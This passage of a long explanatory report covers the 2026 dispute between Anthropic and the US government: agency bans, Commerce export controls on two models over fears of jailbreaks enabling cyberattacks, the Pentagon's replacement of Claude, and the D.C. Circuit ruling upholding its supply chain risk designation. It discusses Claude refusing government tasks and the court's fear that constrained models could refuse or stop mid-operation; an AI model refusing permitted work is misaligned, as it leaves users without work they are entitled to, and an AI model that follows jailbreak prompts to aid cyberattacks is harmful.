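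The General Services Administration (GSA) matters more than most agencies because others buy through it. In August 2025 it announced an agreement with Anthropic to supply Claude Gov to all three branches of the federal government. Six months later, on the day of the directive, it suspended Claude on its shared AI platform. Lin set aside the GSA's order to stop using Claude, but her ruling does not require the agency to offer it. The GSA could still reject Claude for reasons unrelated to the directive.

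The GSA could also write an "all lawful uses" term into its standard AI contracts. The August ruling would not obviously prevent this, because Lin left agencies free to choose their suppliers lawfully. Anthropic would then face the Pentagon's demand across the civilian government, even without a designation. It is unclear from coverage of the August ruling whether the GSA has restored Claude or changed its standard terms.

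The injunction also excludes decisions the Federal Housing Finance Agency makes in running the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as their conservator, though it covers the agency itself. These decisions are excluded because the government argued that a statute stops courts from interfering with the agency in that role, and Anthropic did not respond to the argument.

### The export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

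While the Justice Department was defending the directive, Anthropic was settling a different dispute with the Commerce Department. In June 2026, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then the company's most advanced models, were under export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology abroad. The government feared that malicious users would "jailbreak" the models, using prompts that get around the safeguards, and use them for powerful cyberattacks. This account comes from 杨's report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *美商务部长称Anthropic已化解与政府分歧，五角大楼：仍将其列为供应链风险*.

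Commerce worried that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop outsiders from misusing the models, while the Pentagon objected that Anthropic placed too many limits on the military's use of them. An agreement with Commerce therefore did not have to involve the two restrictions.

Relations with the White House had already started to improve. On 5 June, *Anthropic-White House tensions ease, but AI firm still labeled a security ‘risk’* (Sunil, 2026) described warmer ties but a continuing dispute with the Pentagon. Later that month, President Trump met Amodei at the G7 summit. Trump then told Axios that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" and that he no longer saw it as a national security threat, according to *Trump says he no longer views Anthropic as a national security threat* (Constantin, 2026), published on 19 June. He also hinted that he might ease the restrictions on the two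 models.

Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, did much of the work of repairing the relationship. Curi (2026) reported in *Lutnick*, an Axios article from early September, that Brown spoke several times with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. She wrote that personality differences had made the clash worse. The government lifted the controls in late June, which allowed Anthropic to release both models after a shutdown that TechSpot attributes to security concerns. The agreement did not settle the lawsuit over the designations.

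Trump had said in an interview that Anthropic was no longer a threat, but this did not change the government's position in court either. On 24 June, five days after Constantin's report, the Justice Department asked Lin to uphold the measures against Anthropic. At the end of July, its lawyer was still telling her that the Pentagon could not trust the company, and the department continued to defend Trump's order that every agency drop Anthropic.

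The government explored what Mythos could do despite the lawsuit. Lin wrote in August that officials were "even now" discussing work with Anthropic on the model in a range of sensitive areas. Several of those contacts began in April, before the June agreement, so the government's interest in the model did not depend on a settlement with Commerce.

### Lutnick's remarks and the Pentagon's reply

Five days after the August ruling, Axios' Mike Allen asked Lutnick whether he trusted Amodei. Lutnick replied, "We trust Anthropic," explaining that the company had done what the administration asked and was "back on the right side". On 2 September he told Bloomberg Television that Anthropic had come to its senses and that its differences with the government were settled, as 杨 reported.

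Lutnick made these remarks around a meeting of G20 technology ministers in North Carolina, where he introduced Brown and interviewed him on stage. Brown praised a Trump post about the economic benefits of data centers and mentioned Anthropic's support for the administration's pledge on electricity costs. Curi said companies know that agreeing with the administration in this way helps them with their own policy goals. Brown had also become more prominent in Anthropic's dealings with the White House, whereas Amodei had been the public face of the dispute.

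The Pentagon contradicted Lutnick the next day. Michael, the under secretary who had written the memorandum against Anthropic, posted on X that the company was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" at the Pentagon and "for the Defense Industrial Base". *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) concluded that the administration was "not entirely aligned" on the company.

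Michael's post was correct only because the second designation was still in effect. Lin had canceled the first a week earlier, and Michael mentioned neither lawsuit. His statement about the defense industrial base was also broader than the remaining designation, which lets defense contractors use Claude for other customers. A contractor who read only the post might drop Claude altogether to be safe. As of September, Anthropic was the only American company the government had ever designated in this way, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

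Lutnick's remarks were awkward for the government's lawyers, who had come to rely heavily on distrust of Anthropic. Lin had written that "trust" was the only factor particular to the company that they still relied on, and now a cabinet member had announced that the administration trusted it. Lutnick was also a defendant in the San Francisco case, where Lin had just found that his department violated Anthropic's constitutional rights.

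Even so, the remarks had little legal weight. The decision to exclude Anthropic from Pentagon contracts was Hegseth's, and courts normally judge such a decision on what the agency knew at the time, not on what the head of another department says six months later. It is also unclear whether Lutnick meant to include the Pentagon dispute. "They've done what we asked" fits the dispute over export controls, which he had helped to resolve, but not the Pentagon's request, because Anthropic had not accepted the "all lawful uses" term.

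### Divided government or military exception

The administration may have had a single policy with an exception for the military. Commerce and the Pentagon were dealing with different problems, so one could settle while the other did not. Michael limited his reply to the Pentagon and its suppliers, and did not object to civilian agencies using Claude. A government might also reasonably accept more risk from an AI model that helps with civilian paperwork than from one that supports a military operation.

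However, the administration had defended a broader ban in court. The presidential directive applied to every agency, and the Justice Department was still asking Lin to uphold it at the end of July. Lin's injunctions, not the White House, first limited the ban to military work. Without them, civilian agencies would still have been under orders to stop using Claude when Lutnick appeared on stage with one of its makers.

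The supposed exception does not separate the military from the rest of the government either. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly starting to deploy Mythos in April, a few weeks after the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products off its systems. An exception could still make sense if the Pentagon distinguished between defensive cybersecurity and combat operations, but Michael did not make that distinction in his post. He described Anthropic as a risk to the whole department.

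The evidence fits a divided government better than a deliberate exception for the military. Officials who wanted Anthropic's newest models found ways to work with the company, Hegseth and Michael did not change their position, and the Justice Department defended measures that other parts of the government had partly abandoned. The outcome looked like a military exception mainly because the only measure still in force, the second designation, covered only the Pentagon.

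An appeal against the August ruling would help test this reading. If the administration had settled on an exception for the military, it would have little reason to fight for a directive aimed at civilian agencies. It might still appeal to protect the president's power to issue such orders, or to remove the finding that Hegseth had retaliated against a critic. An appeal limited to the first designation would fit a military exception. If the administration also tried to revive the directive, that would be hard to reconcile with Lutnick's claim that the differences were settled.

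## How the Pentagon replaced Claude after the ruling

The Pentagon kept removing Claude after 27 August because Lin had left it free to change suppliers and the second designation still excluded Anthropic from its contracts. The removal had also been under way for nearly six months by then, and the Pentagon's own deadline for it was 29 September. The appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation on 25 September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

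### The removal deadlines

In a memo dated 6 March, Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all the department's systems and networks, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defense and cyber warfare, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Contractors also had 180 days to stop using the products in Pentagon work. Davies warned that adversaries could exploit vulnerabilities in the Pentagon's daily operations, with potentially catastrophic results for troops. In his memorandum of the same week, Michael had described a different danger, sabotage by Anthropic itself.

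Davies also allowed exemptions, which only she could grant. A unit had to show that it needed Claude for mission-critical work in direct support of national security operations and that it had "no viable alternative", and it had to submit a plan for limiting the risk. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reported that exempted units could keep Claude beyond the phase-out only "in rare and extraordinary circumstances". It is unclear whether Davies granted any exemptions.

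The exemption fits poorly with the claim that Claude endangered the military, since it would have kept the model in the operations where sabotage could do the most harm. The military was using Claude in its operations against Iran at the time, and Davies may have judged that losing it during a war was more dangerous than keeping it.

The deadline then moved, as Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) found from internal memos:

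| Order | Who had to act | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's announcement, 27 February | The Pentagon | 27 August |
| Davies's first memo, 6 March | The Pentagon and its contractors | 2 September |
| Davies's second memo, 2 April | The Pentagon and its contractors | 29 September |
| Air Force Research Laboratory memo, 9 July | The laboratory's contractors | Report any use by 1 August, remove it by 1 September |

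Davies's second memo is almost identical to her first, except that she no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". She dated it 2 April, the day the seven-day delay on Lin's March injunction ran out. Breaking Defense did not learn why she changed the text, but the injunction is a likely reason. An order that did not mention the risk looked more like an ordinary choice of software, which the injunction allowed. If that was why she changed it, the Pentagon had prepared for a defeat in San Francisco almost five months before the August ruling.

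The order moved slowly down the hierarchy. The Air Force issued its own version, less than a page long, on 21 May. Seven weeks later, its research laboratory wrote to contractors and set them an earlier deadline, to leave time for paperwork and contract changes. It asked them to look for Anthropic's products anywhere in their systems, although the second designation covers only their work for the Pentagon.

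Even finding the products that used Claude was difficult, because software companies often build on one another's services and a contractor may not know that an application sends requests to Claude. Breaking Defense pointed out in July that a court defeat could force agencies and contractors to undo much of the work of removing it. The laboratory's deadline for removal came five days after Lin's ruling, which did not require anyone to reinstate Claude.

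### What replacing a model involves

Maven collects data from many sources, picks out points of military interest and speeds up targeting decisions. A person familiar with the military's use of Claude told CBS News that it mainly searched large numbers of intelligence reports for patterns and summarized what it found. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, compared Claude to a chatbot that sat "on top" of existing software. She said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that it had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon.

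A source close to Palantir told the magazine that exchanging one model for another is simple. Most of the work is in what surrounds the model, and it goes roughly as follows:

1. The new model has to run on the military's classified cloud. Claude got there early partly because it was the easiest model to deploy on Amazon's cloud, which supplies the largest share of the Pentagon's capacity, according to Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026). Its main rivals had closer ties to other clouds: Google to its own, OpenAI to Microsoft's and xAI to Oracle's.
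2. Security officials review the model and approve it for classified data. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes many months.
3. Engineers reconfigure the data that goes into the model. They also have to reconsider how to share data in real time with the intelligence agencies, which used Claude widely themselves.
4. Palantir rebuilds the parts of Maven that depended on Claude. Developers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to create many of Maven's prompts and workflows (automated series of tasks), according to Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026). Instructions written for one model may work less well with another.
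5. The military tests whether the replacement does what it expects.
6. Users learn where the new model goes wrong. People who worked with Claude for months knew which answers to check twice. Kahn worried that they would go on looking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

Estimates of how long it would take to replace Claude varied widely. In February, people familiar with the dispute told Defense One that the military might go three months or more without a comparable tool on its classified networks, and that fully replacing Claude could take a year or longer. In a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times (2026), Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certification alone takes 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an old one. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, expected to need more than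 a month just to start moving the work on Iran off Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that colleagues were "slow-rolling" the switch away from Claude because they were still building workflows with it. Developers did not want to lose the agents they had made to search large amounts of data. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping for a settlement before the six months ended. Contractors had to choose between committing to another supplier and removing Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly.

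Others obeyed at once. One official said staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this" and that some had gone back to searching data by hand in Excel. The Marine Corps had already ruled out Claude for its own use of Maven by 20 March, Colonel Arlon Smith told Rozouvan and Barton in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*.

### How much was gone by October

Michael gave the fullest public account of the removal at a defense industry conference on 10 September, two weeks after the August ruling. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes what he told reporters about classified systems: "I'd say about 90% has transitioned." He said all the work in Maven and Palantir's other software had moved "months ago" and the Pentagon would finish the rest by the end of September.

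He did not say what the 90% measured. It could be the share of systems, users or work, and these could differ greatly if the remaining 10% included a heavily used system. But his completion date matches Davies's second memo and what Harlow, the government's lawyer, had told Lin in July.

His date for Maven is vaguer. Based on Stanley's estimate in March, the switch is unlikely to have begun before late April. In early June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Maven could therefore have switched in late spring or early summer, which would be much faster than the forecasts.

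On stage, Michael also explained why the Pentagon's defeat in San Francisco had not changed its plans. He accused Anthropic of shopping for a favorable court there and called the Washington case "the more important one". He said the D.C. Circuit was a higher court and more attentive to national security. It had not suspended the second designation, so Anthropic was still designated a supply chain risk. He expected a decision within a month or two, and it came 15 days later.

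Michael was right about which case mattered to the Pentagon's contracts, but his comparison of the two courts is less convincing. The D.C. Circuit ranks above trial courts, but it does not hear appeals from California, so it could not overturn Lin's ruling. The charge that Anthropic shopped for a court is also weak, because the company has its headquarters in San Francisco.

A statement in early October said that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, but the BBC's sources said that Claude had still been in Maven the week before. Both could be true, because the Pentagon's deadline fell at about that time and the last users could have lost access then. The sources' account is much harder to reconcile with Michael's, which was that *all* the Maven work had moved months earlier.

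A few explanations could reconcile these accounts. Davies could have exempted a unit that used Maven, though Michael's "all" makes that unlikely. Reuters reported in March that Palantir also has Maven-related contracts with national security agencies outside the Pentagon, and those agencies may have kept Claude longer. Or the sources may have meant prompts and workflows that developers had made with Claude Code, which could remain in the software after Claude was removed.

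No public evidence supports any of these explanations. If military analysts were still sending questions to Claude through Maven in late September, Michael's account was wrong on its most important point. When the judges in Washington refused a stay in April, they cited the burden of prolonging the Pentagon's dealings with Anthropic, which gave Michael a reason to present the change as nearly complete. Continued use would also matter to the government's case, because it would mean the Pentagon was still relying on Claude in its main AI system almost seven months after Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk to such systems.

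### The models that took over

The Pentagon uses commercial models in two separate settings. GenAI.mil is for unclassified work, including sensitive material that the Pentagon does not publish. Its models need approval at Impact Level 5, the highest level for unclassified data. Maven and other intelligence and combat systems run on classified networks, which use Impact Levels 6 and 7. The three companies that replaced Anthropic reached the two settings at different times:

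| Company and model | GenAI.mil | Classified networks |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini | December 2025 | Agreement announced 1 May 2026 |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | 31 August 2026 | First deal within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting; further agreement announced 1 May |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX), Grok | 31 August 2026 | Approved in late February 2026; agreement announced 1 May |

xAI's approval came in the week of Hegseth's ultimatum, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon therefore had a second leading model cleared for classified work before it designated Anthropic, though clearance did not mean that the model was ready to do Claude's job. An official had conceded earlier that month that Claude would be difficult to replace quickly because its rivals were "just behind" in specialized government uses, in Axios' *Pentagon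 threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

Adding new models to GenAI.mil took longer. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the addition on 9 February, and a Pentagon official expected more leading models on the platform before the summer. ChatGPT and Grok arrived on 31 August, the Monday after Lin's ruling. The Pentagon had also planned to add Claude until the dispute ended that plan, according to DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. This timeline suggests that the launch had been in preparation for months and was not a response to the ruling.

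More than 1.7 million of the Pentagon's roughly 3 million staff had used the platform by the end of August, MeriTalk reported. Hegseth had told all staff to log in when it opened, and the Pentagon's news service suggested that they could now ask three models for "a first, second and third opinion", according to Lopez in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. The platform's version of ChatGPT is for documents, planning, logistics and administration. A person familiar with OpenAI's work cited filling out travel forms as an example.

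Michael told reporters that Maven users who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT liked it "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok faster than either. In March, by contrast, an IT contractor told Reuters that Claude was "the best" and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

Both could be right, since the models changed a great deal in those six months. But Michael had led the campaign against Anthropic, and he offered no test results or survey of users. Maven's users may also have compared the latest ChatGPT with an old Claude, since the Pentagon had little reason to install a newer version of a model it was removing.

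Officials who spoke to Vincent anonymously disagreed about GenAI.mil. One refused to look at any work that staff had not run through AI at least once, partly to make them learn. Another paid for Claude privately and said it did in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems. This official blamed the platform more than its models, because it offered no way to connect them to other software, build agents or use AI inside an email inbox. The Pentagon's AI office was teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents that summer, so the tools may have differed across the department.

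### Several suppliers on the same terms

Michael said in September that relying on a single model had been a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic". He argued that the leading company changes every month or even every week, so a military with only one supplier could end up with an inferior model. The Pentagon had never meant to buy from Anthropic alone, as its four awards of July 2025 show, but Claude was the only leading model available on its classified networks before 2026.

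Hegseth's January instruction to write "any lawful use" into every AI contract set the terms for the new suppliers. By the end of February, OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to allow lawful uses in general, according to Michigan Public. In early March, Michael said in a podcast interview that he wanted all the companies, and on the same terms (Fortune, 2026).

The largest step came on 1 May, when the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from eight companies on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, which was added later that day (Breaking Defense, 2026). Not all of them make competing chatbots; Nvidia is best known for chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle run the clouds on which other companies' models operate.

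The agreements cover "lawful operational use", according to the announcement quoted by DefenseScoop (2026). It is unclear how much money they involve or how closely their terms follow Hegseth's instruction. In July, Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about safeguards in its AI contracts.

Having several suppliers on the same terms strengthens the Pentagon's bargaining position. When Claude was the only leading model on classified networks, Anthropic's refusal jeopardized work that no other model was ready to do. Now a company that asks for its own restrictions risks losing the work to a competitor that has already accepted the Pentagon's terms. That risk could discourage suppliers from objecting to particular uses, even if no one threatens them with a designation.

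Michael's argument for using a variety of models is also a reason not to exclude Anthropic. If nobody can tell which company will lead next month, excluding one of the strongest developers leaves the military worse off whenever that company is ahead. Michael would answer that the Pentagon cannot trust Anthropic, but that objection is separate from his argument about depending on a single model.

The new policy does not reduce the Pentagon's dependence on Palantir. In March the Pentagon reportedly made Maven a "program of record", a status that makes it easier to adopt across the military, according to Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026). Palantir's Maven-related contracts with the Pentagon and other security agencies could be worth more than $1 billion, several times the maximum value of Anthropic's canceled award. An official told DefenseScoop in August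 that the Pentagon was building its systems to prevent "AI vendor lock", in which a customer cannot easily leave a supplier. Maven can now switch between models, but replacing Maven would mean moving the Pentagon's data, workflows and users to another system.

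## The September appeals court ruling for the Pentagon

On 25 September 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The majority held that the Pentagon could treat Claude as a supply chain risk because Anthropic builds limits into the model, whatever its reasons. It also held that Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing a contract term and had not punished it for its views.

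The judges had shown which way they were leaning at the hearing in May. Katsas said that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government. Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach". The D.C. Circuit lists one outside brief supporting the Pentagon and 15 supporting Anthropic, including briefs from former judges, retired officers, Catholic theologians and employees of OpenAI and Google.

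### What the 2018 law counts as a risk

Under the 2018 law's definition of a supply chain risk, someone must be able to "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" the design, production, operation or upkeep of an information technology product. That person must also do it so as to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how the product works or the information on it.

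Anthropic argued that the definition should require ill intent because Congress was thinking of hostile states and other bad actors. Katsas disagreed after a long analysis of the wording. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, summarizes that analysis. Katsas took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow", and neither meaning involves a bad motive or secrecy. On this reading, a company manipulates its product when it deliberately designs it to behave in a certain way, and it denies a function when the design makes the product refuse a request.

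The majority was willing to assume that Anthropic had "noble intentions". But in a passage quoted by Bot Mutiny, Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

The wording gives some support to both sides. Congress put "maliciously" in front of only one of the verbs, which suggests that the others do not require malice. But if all skillful design counts as manipulation, the more specific verbs before it add little, and judges usually avoid a reading that makes part of a law pointless.

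### The limits inside Claude

Katsas used Anthropic's own account of how it trains Claude to argue that the company's conduct fits the definition. Anthropic has blocked Claude from helping make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a written set of principles. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said this training makes Claude balance helpfulness against avoiding harm and respect values such as individual privacy and political freedom. Amodei has described the result as an "identity, character, values, and personality".

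Anthropic presents this training as a safety measure. The Pentagon could see it as a reason to doubt that Claude would follow every instruction, since a model trained to protect privacy might refuse a lawful surveillance task.

Anthropic replied that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'" for a model already in use, and evidence of this had persuaded Lin in August. Katsas answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior every time it trains a new version. He wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", so it would eventually have to install those versions.

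The majority also said that Claude's restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. The government's main example in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California was the CDC incident, which involved the commercial version of Claude. In her order, Lin also noted that nothing in the record showed the CDC was unhappy with the outcome. These points matter less if intent is irrelevant, because even an accidental refusal shows that training can deny a function. They are still relevant to how likely such a refusal is in Claude Gov, the version made for national security users.

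This argument is weakest where it connects Claude's training to the two restrictions, which existed only in the contract. If Amodei had signed the "all lawful uses" term on 27 February, the copy of Claude on the Pentagon's systems would have behaved as before. Other developers also train their models to refuse some requests.

The Pentagon could reply that a supplier who accepts "all lawful uses" has at least agreed that the military may use the model for any lawful task. Anthropic had declined, which might indicate how it would train the next version. But that prediction is based on the company's attitude, which is somewhat inconsistent with an opinion that gives so little weight to Anthropic's motives.

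### The operation abroad

The majority also cited as evidence the episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Katsas described it as a dispute over whether the contract barred using Claude in an "ongoing overseas military operation", which left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work as needed. Michael had written that the episode "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working."

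According to Reuters, Katsas wrote that Hegseth had raised the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down unexpectedly and important operations failing.

This is a better argument than the government's earlier one about sabotage, because two honest parties can disagree about what a contract allows. A commander who learns of such a disagreement during an operation has a problem even if nobody meant harm.

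But the evidence for it was thin. As Lin had pointed out, the record did not show what the executive had asked, and Amodei had said publicly in February that the company had never objected to particular operations. Anthropic also could not have shut Claude down during an operation. A contract dispute might have led the company to threaten a lawsuit or withhold the next version, which would be serious but would not make the software stop working in combat.

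Lin and Katsas read the episode differently partly because they needed different evidence. Lin looked for a reason to suspect Anthropic of planning sabotage, and an executive's question did not provide one. Katsas needed only enough support for the Pentagon's view that Claude might not be available when the military wanted it.

### The clean break

Even when a risk exists, the 2018 law allows an exclusion only if "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". A less intrusive measure might have been to remove Claude from combat systems but let contractors keep using it for routine paperwork.

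The majority held that Hegseth did not have to work through such options and could make "a clean break instead of courting the delay, expense, and uncertainty" of examining every possible use of Claude by each of the Pentagon's main contractors.

This makes the requirement easy to satisfy. A complete exclusion will nearly always be quicker than a detailed review, so an agency could give the same reason in almost any case. Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, offered exemptions in March, which also shows that the Pentagon could examine individual uses. However, reviewing a handful of requests is much easier than reviewing the whole defense industry.

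### Notice and urgency

Hegseth had claimed urgency to skip the advance notice that the 2018 law normally requires. Anthropic disputed the urgency in its March request for a stay, telling the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon was barring contractors from using Claude while requiring Anthropic to keep supplying the model for up to six months.

The majority held that any mistake about notice was harmless. Anthropic had since seen the supporting materials and asked Hegseth to reconsider, and he refused on 3 June. The company had "already mounted a failed challenge", so it could not show that an earlier hearing would have helped.

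Anthropic had filed a second petition, against the refusal of 3 June. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) described this petition as a protective step. The court rejected both petitions together.

The majority rejected the constitutional claim for a similar reason. It held that because the Pentagon had needed to move quickly, due process allowed it to notify Anthropic and hear its response after the exclusion.

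The refusal in June to reconsider is some evidence that an earlier response from Anthropic would have made no difference. But by then Hegseth had publicly accused Anthropic of betrayal, defended the designation in two courts and spent three months removing Claude. An official may find it much harder to reverse a decision after all that than to listen before making it. If a failed request for reconsideration always makes the lack of notice harmless, an agency can act without hearing from the supplier first and fix the omission by rejecting its objections later.

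### Contract terms or speech

Katsas accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety and that the exclusion had seriously harmed the company. But he concluded that the retaliation claim failed because the advocacy had not caused the exclusion.

He relied mainly on the order of events, in a passage that Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025 and wanted to expand the relationship. Amodei published his long essay on AI weapons in January 2026, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. It acted against the company only after Amodei refused the "all lawful uses" term for the final time on 26 February.

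Anthropic pointed to Hegseth's post of 27 February, which attacked its "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology". Katsas wrote that such language is seldom a good basis for judging whether the government acted lawfully. He concluded that the "nub of this dispute was contractual". He thought the post itself was mainly about the contract, because in it Hegseth demanded access to Claude for "every lawful purpose" and complained of a "veto power" over military decisions.

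The timeline is good evidence that Anthropic's general views on AI safety did not provoke the Pentagon. It is weaker evidence that the company's statements during the dispute did not. Amodei's statement of 26 February both refused to sign and publicly criticized what the Pentagon wanted, so we cannot tell from its timing which of the two Hegseth was reacting to. Hegseth had threatened the designation in his ultimatum two days before Amodei published the refusal, which supports the Pentagon's case. But Michael's memorandum supports Anthropic's, because it listed the company's hostility "through the press" among the reasons for the designation. The passage in Reason discusses Hegseth's post at some length but does not mention that complaint.

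### Henderson's dissent

Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic based only on the meaning of the 2018 law. If the law did not cover what the company had done, Hegseth had no power to use it, and she did not need to decide whether he had also violated the First Amendment.

Henderson used the same methods of interpretation as the majority but began with the words around "manipulate", which comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and maliciously adding unwanted functions. She therefore read it more narrowly, as "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She wrote that the law's legislative history supported this reading because it showed that Congress was concerned about "nefarious actors". She had made a similar point in May, when she told the lawyers that "for the life of me" she saw no evidence of maliciousness by Anthropic.

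Under her reading, the law still applies to American companies because it covers "any person". The Pentagon could use it against a domestic supplier that secretly planted a flaw in its software, but not against one for the "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

Henderson also objected to the consequences of what she called the Pentagon's "sterilized definition". If enforcing a contract limit on a product counts as manipulating it, a supplier able and willing to enforce its terms is certain to manipulate its product, whereas a risk is normally something that may or may not happen. The supplier then becomes a risk as soon as the Pentagon finds those terms unreasonable. She warned that the company replacing Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat".

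Under the dissent's approach, the Pentagon could still refuse to buy Claude, but to keep Claude out of its contractors' work, it would have to negotiate that requirement into their contracts or find another law. That would be slower and might leave gaps, which is a serious drawback if Claude is as unreliable as the Pentagon said. The dissent's approach would also limit the damage when an official's real complaint is that a supplier will not agree to his terms.

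### How the two rulings differ

Both courts were judging the determination that Hegseth signed on 3 March.

| Issue | August ruling (Lin) | September ruling (Katsas and Rao) | Why they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | § 3252 covers covert acts by an "adversary" | The 2018 law covers "any person" and needs no bad motive | Mostly the two laws |
| Record | No basis for suspecting sabotage | Ample support for a risk that Claude would refuse or be unavailable | The two laws, and how much weight to give the same episodes |
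| Motive | The government punished Anthropic for public criticism | The Pentagon acted on the refusal of a contract term | Mostly a real disagreement |
| Notice | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first; no urgency | A response afterwards was enough; any error was harmless | Partly the 2018 law, partly a real disagreement |
| Deference | Even the greatest deference could not save the designation | National security judgments deserve "more deference" | Mostly a real disagreement about how closely to check |

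The two courts' statutory rulings do not contradict each other. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about § 3252, which has a narrower definition than the 2018 law. The majority's reading of the 2018 law would cover a company that openly refuses the Pentagon's terms, even if the company is not an adversary planning sabotage.

This also explains part of the disagreement about the record. Both courts knew that Anthropic cannot access a model once it is deployed and that it trains each new one. Lin rejected most of Michael's theory because Anthropic lacks that access. For Katsas, it was enough that Anthropic trains each new model, because he was concerned about limits that Anthropic openly builds into Claude as well as changes it might hide.

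Lin's case also included the presidential directive and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, and she treated their breadth as a sign of punishment. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, which is easier to explain as a decision about military procurement.

But the difference in scope cannot fully explain why the two courts reached opposite conclusions about motive from the same post, ultimatum and months of negotiation. Lin also found that the first designation was retaliation, and Hegseth had made it in the same determination as the second. The wording of § 3252 has no bearing on why he made it.

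The legal tests differed slightly. Lin had required the government to prove that it would have done the same without the speech. Katsas found no connection between the speech and the exclusion, so he never reached that step.

Lin probably had the better account of the whole campaign against Anthropic, since concern about a contract term does not explain why the Treasury had to stop using Claude. Katsas had a stronger case on the narrower decision in front of him, because the ultimatum tied the designation directly to the contract term and the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years. The press complaint in Michael's memorandum is the main evidence against Katsas's conclusion that speech played no part.

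The 2018 law expressly lets an agency delay notice in an emergency, which gave the Pentagon an argument it did not have under § 3252. But the Constitution's guarantee of due process is the same in both cases. Lin saw no emergency because the dispute had lasted for months and the Pentagon planned to keep using the software for months more. The majority accepted that the Pentagon had to act quickly.

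Lin and the majority disagreed more fundamentally about how closely a judge should examine the government's reasons. Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but she compared its reasons with what officials had said and done at the time. The majority treated weighing a new technology's risks as Hegseth's job and concluded that he "did not transgress any limits on his authority".

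### What each court can do to the other

Neither court can reverse the other. Appeals of Lin's rulings go to the Ninth Circuit, and she has no power over the second designation. Only the Supreme Court could overrule both courts.

Each ruling can still influence the other case. Miller (2026) reported in *Anthropic touts district court win in appellate blacklisting fight* that in early September Anthropic said its win in San Francisco should carry weight in Washington, and the government urged the appeals court to reject the argument. The majority held that Lin's decision did not control its own review. If the Ninth Circuit hears an appeal from the August ruling, it could consider what Katsas wrote about motive but would not have to follow him.

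After 25 September, the combined position was as follows:

- The Pentagon may exclude Anthropic from its contracts and from subcontracts on its work. It may not rely on the first designation, which Lin canceled.
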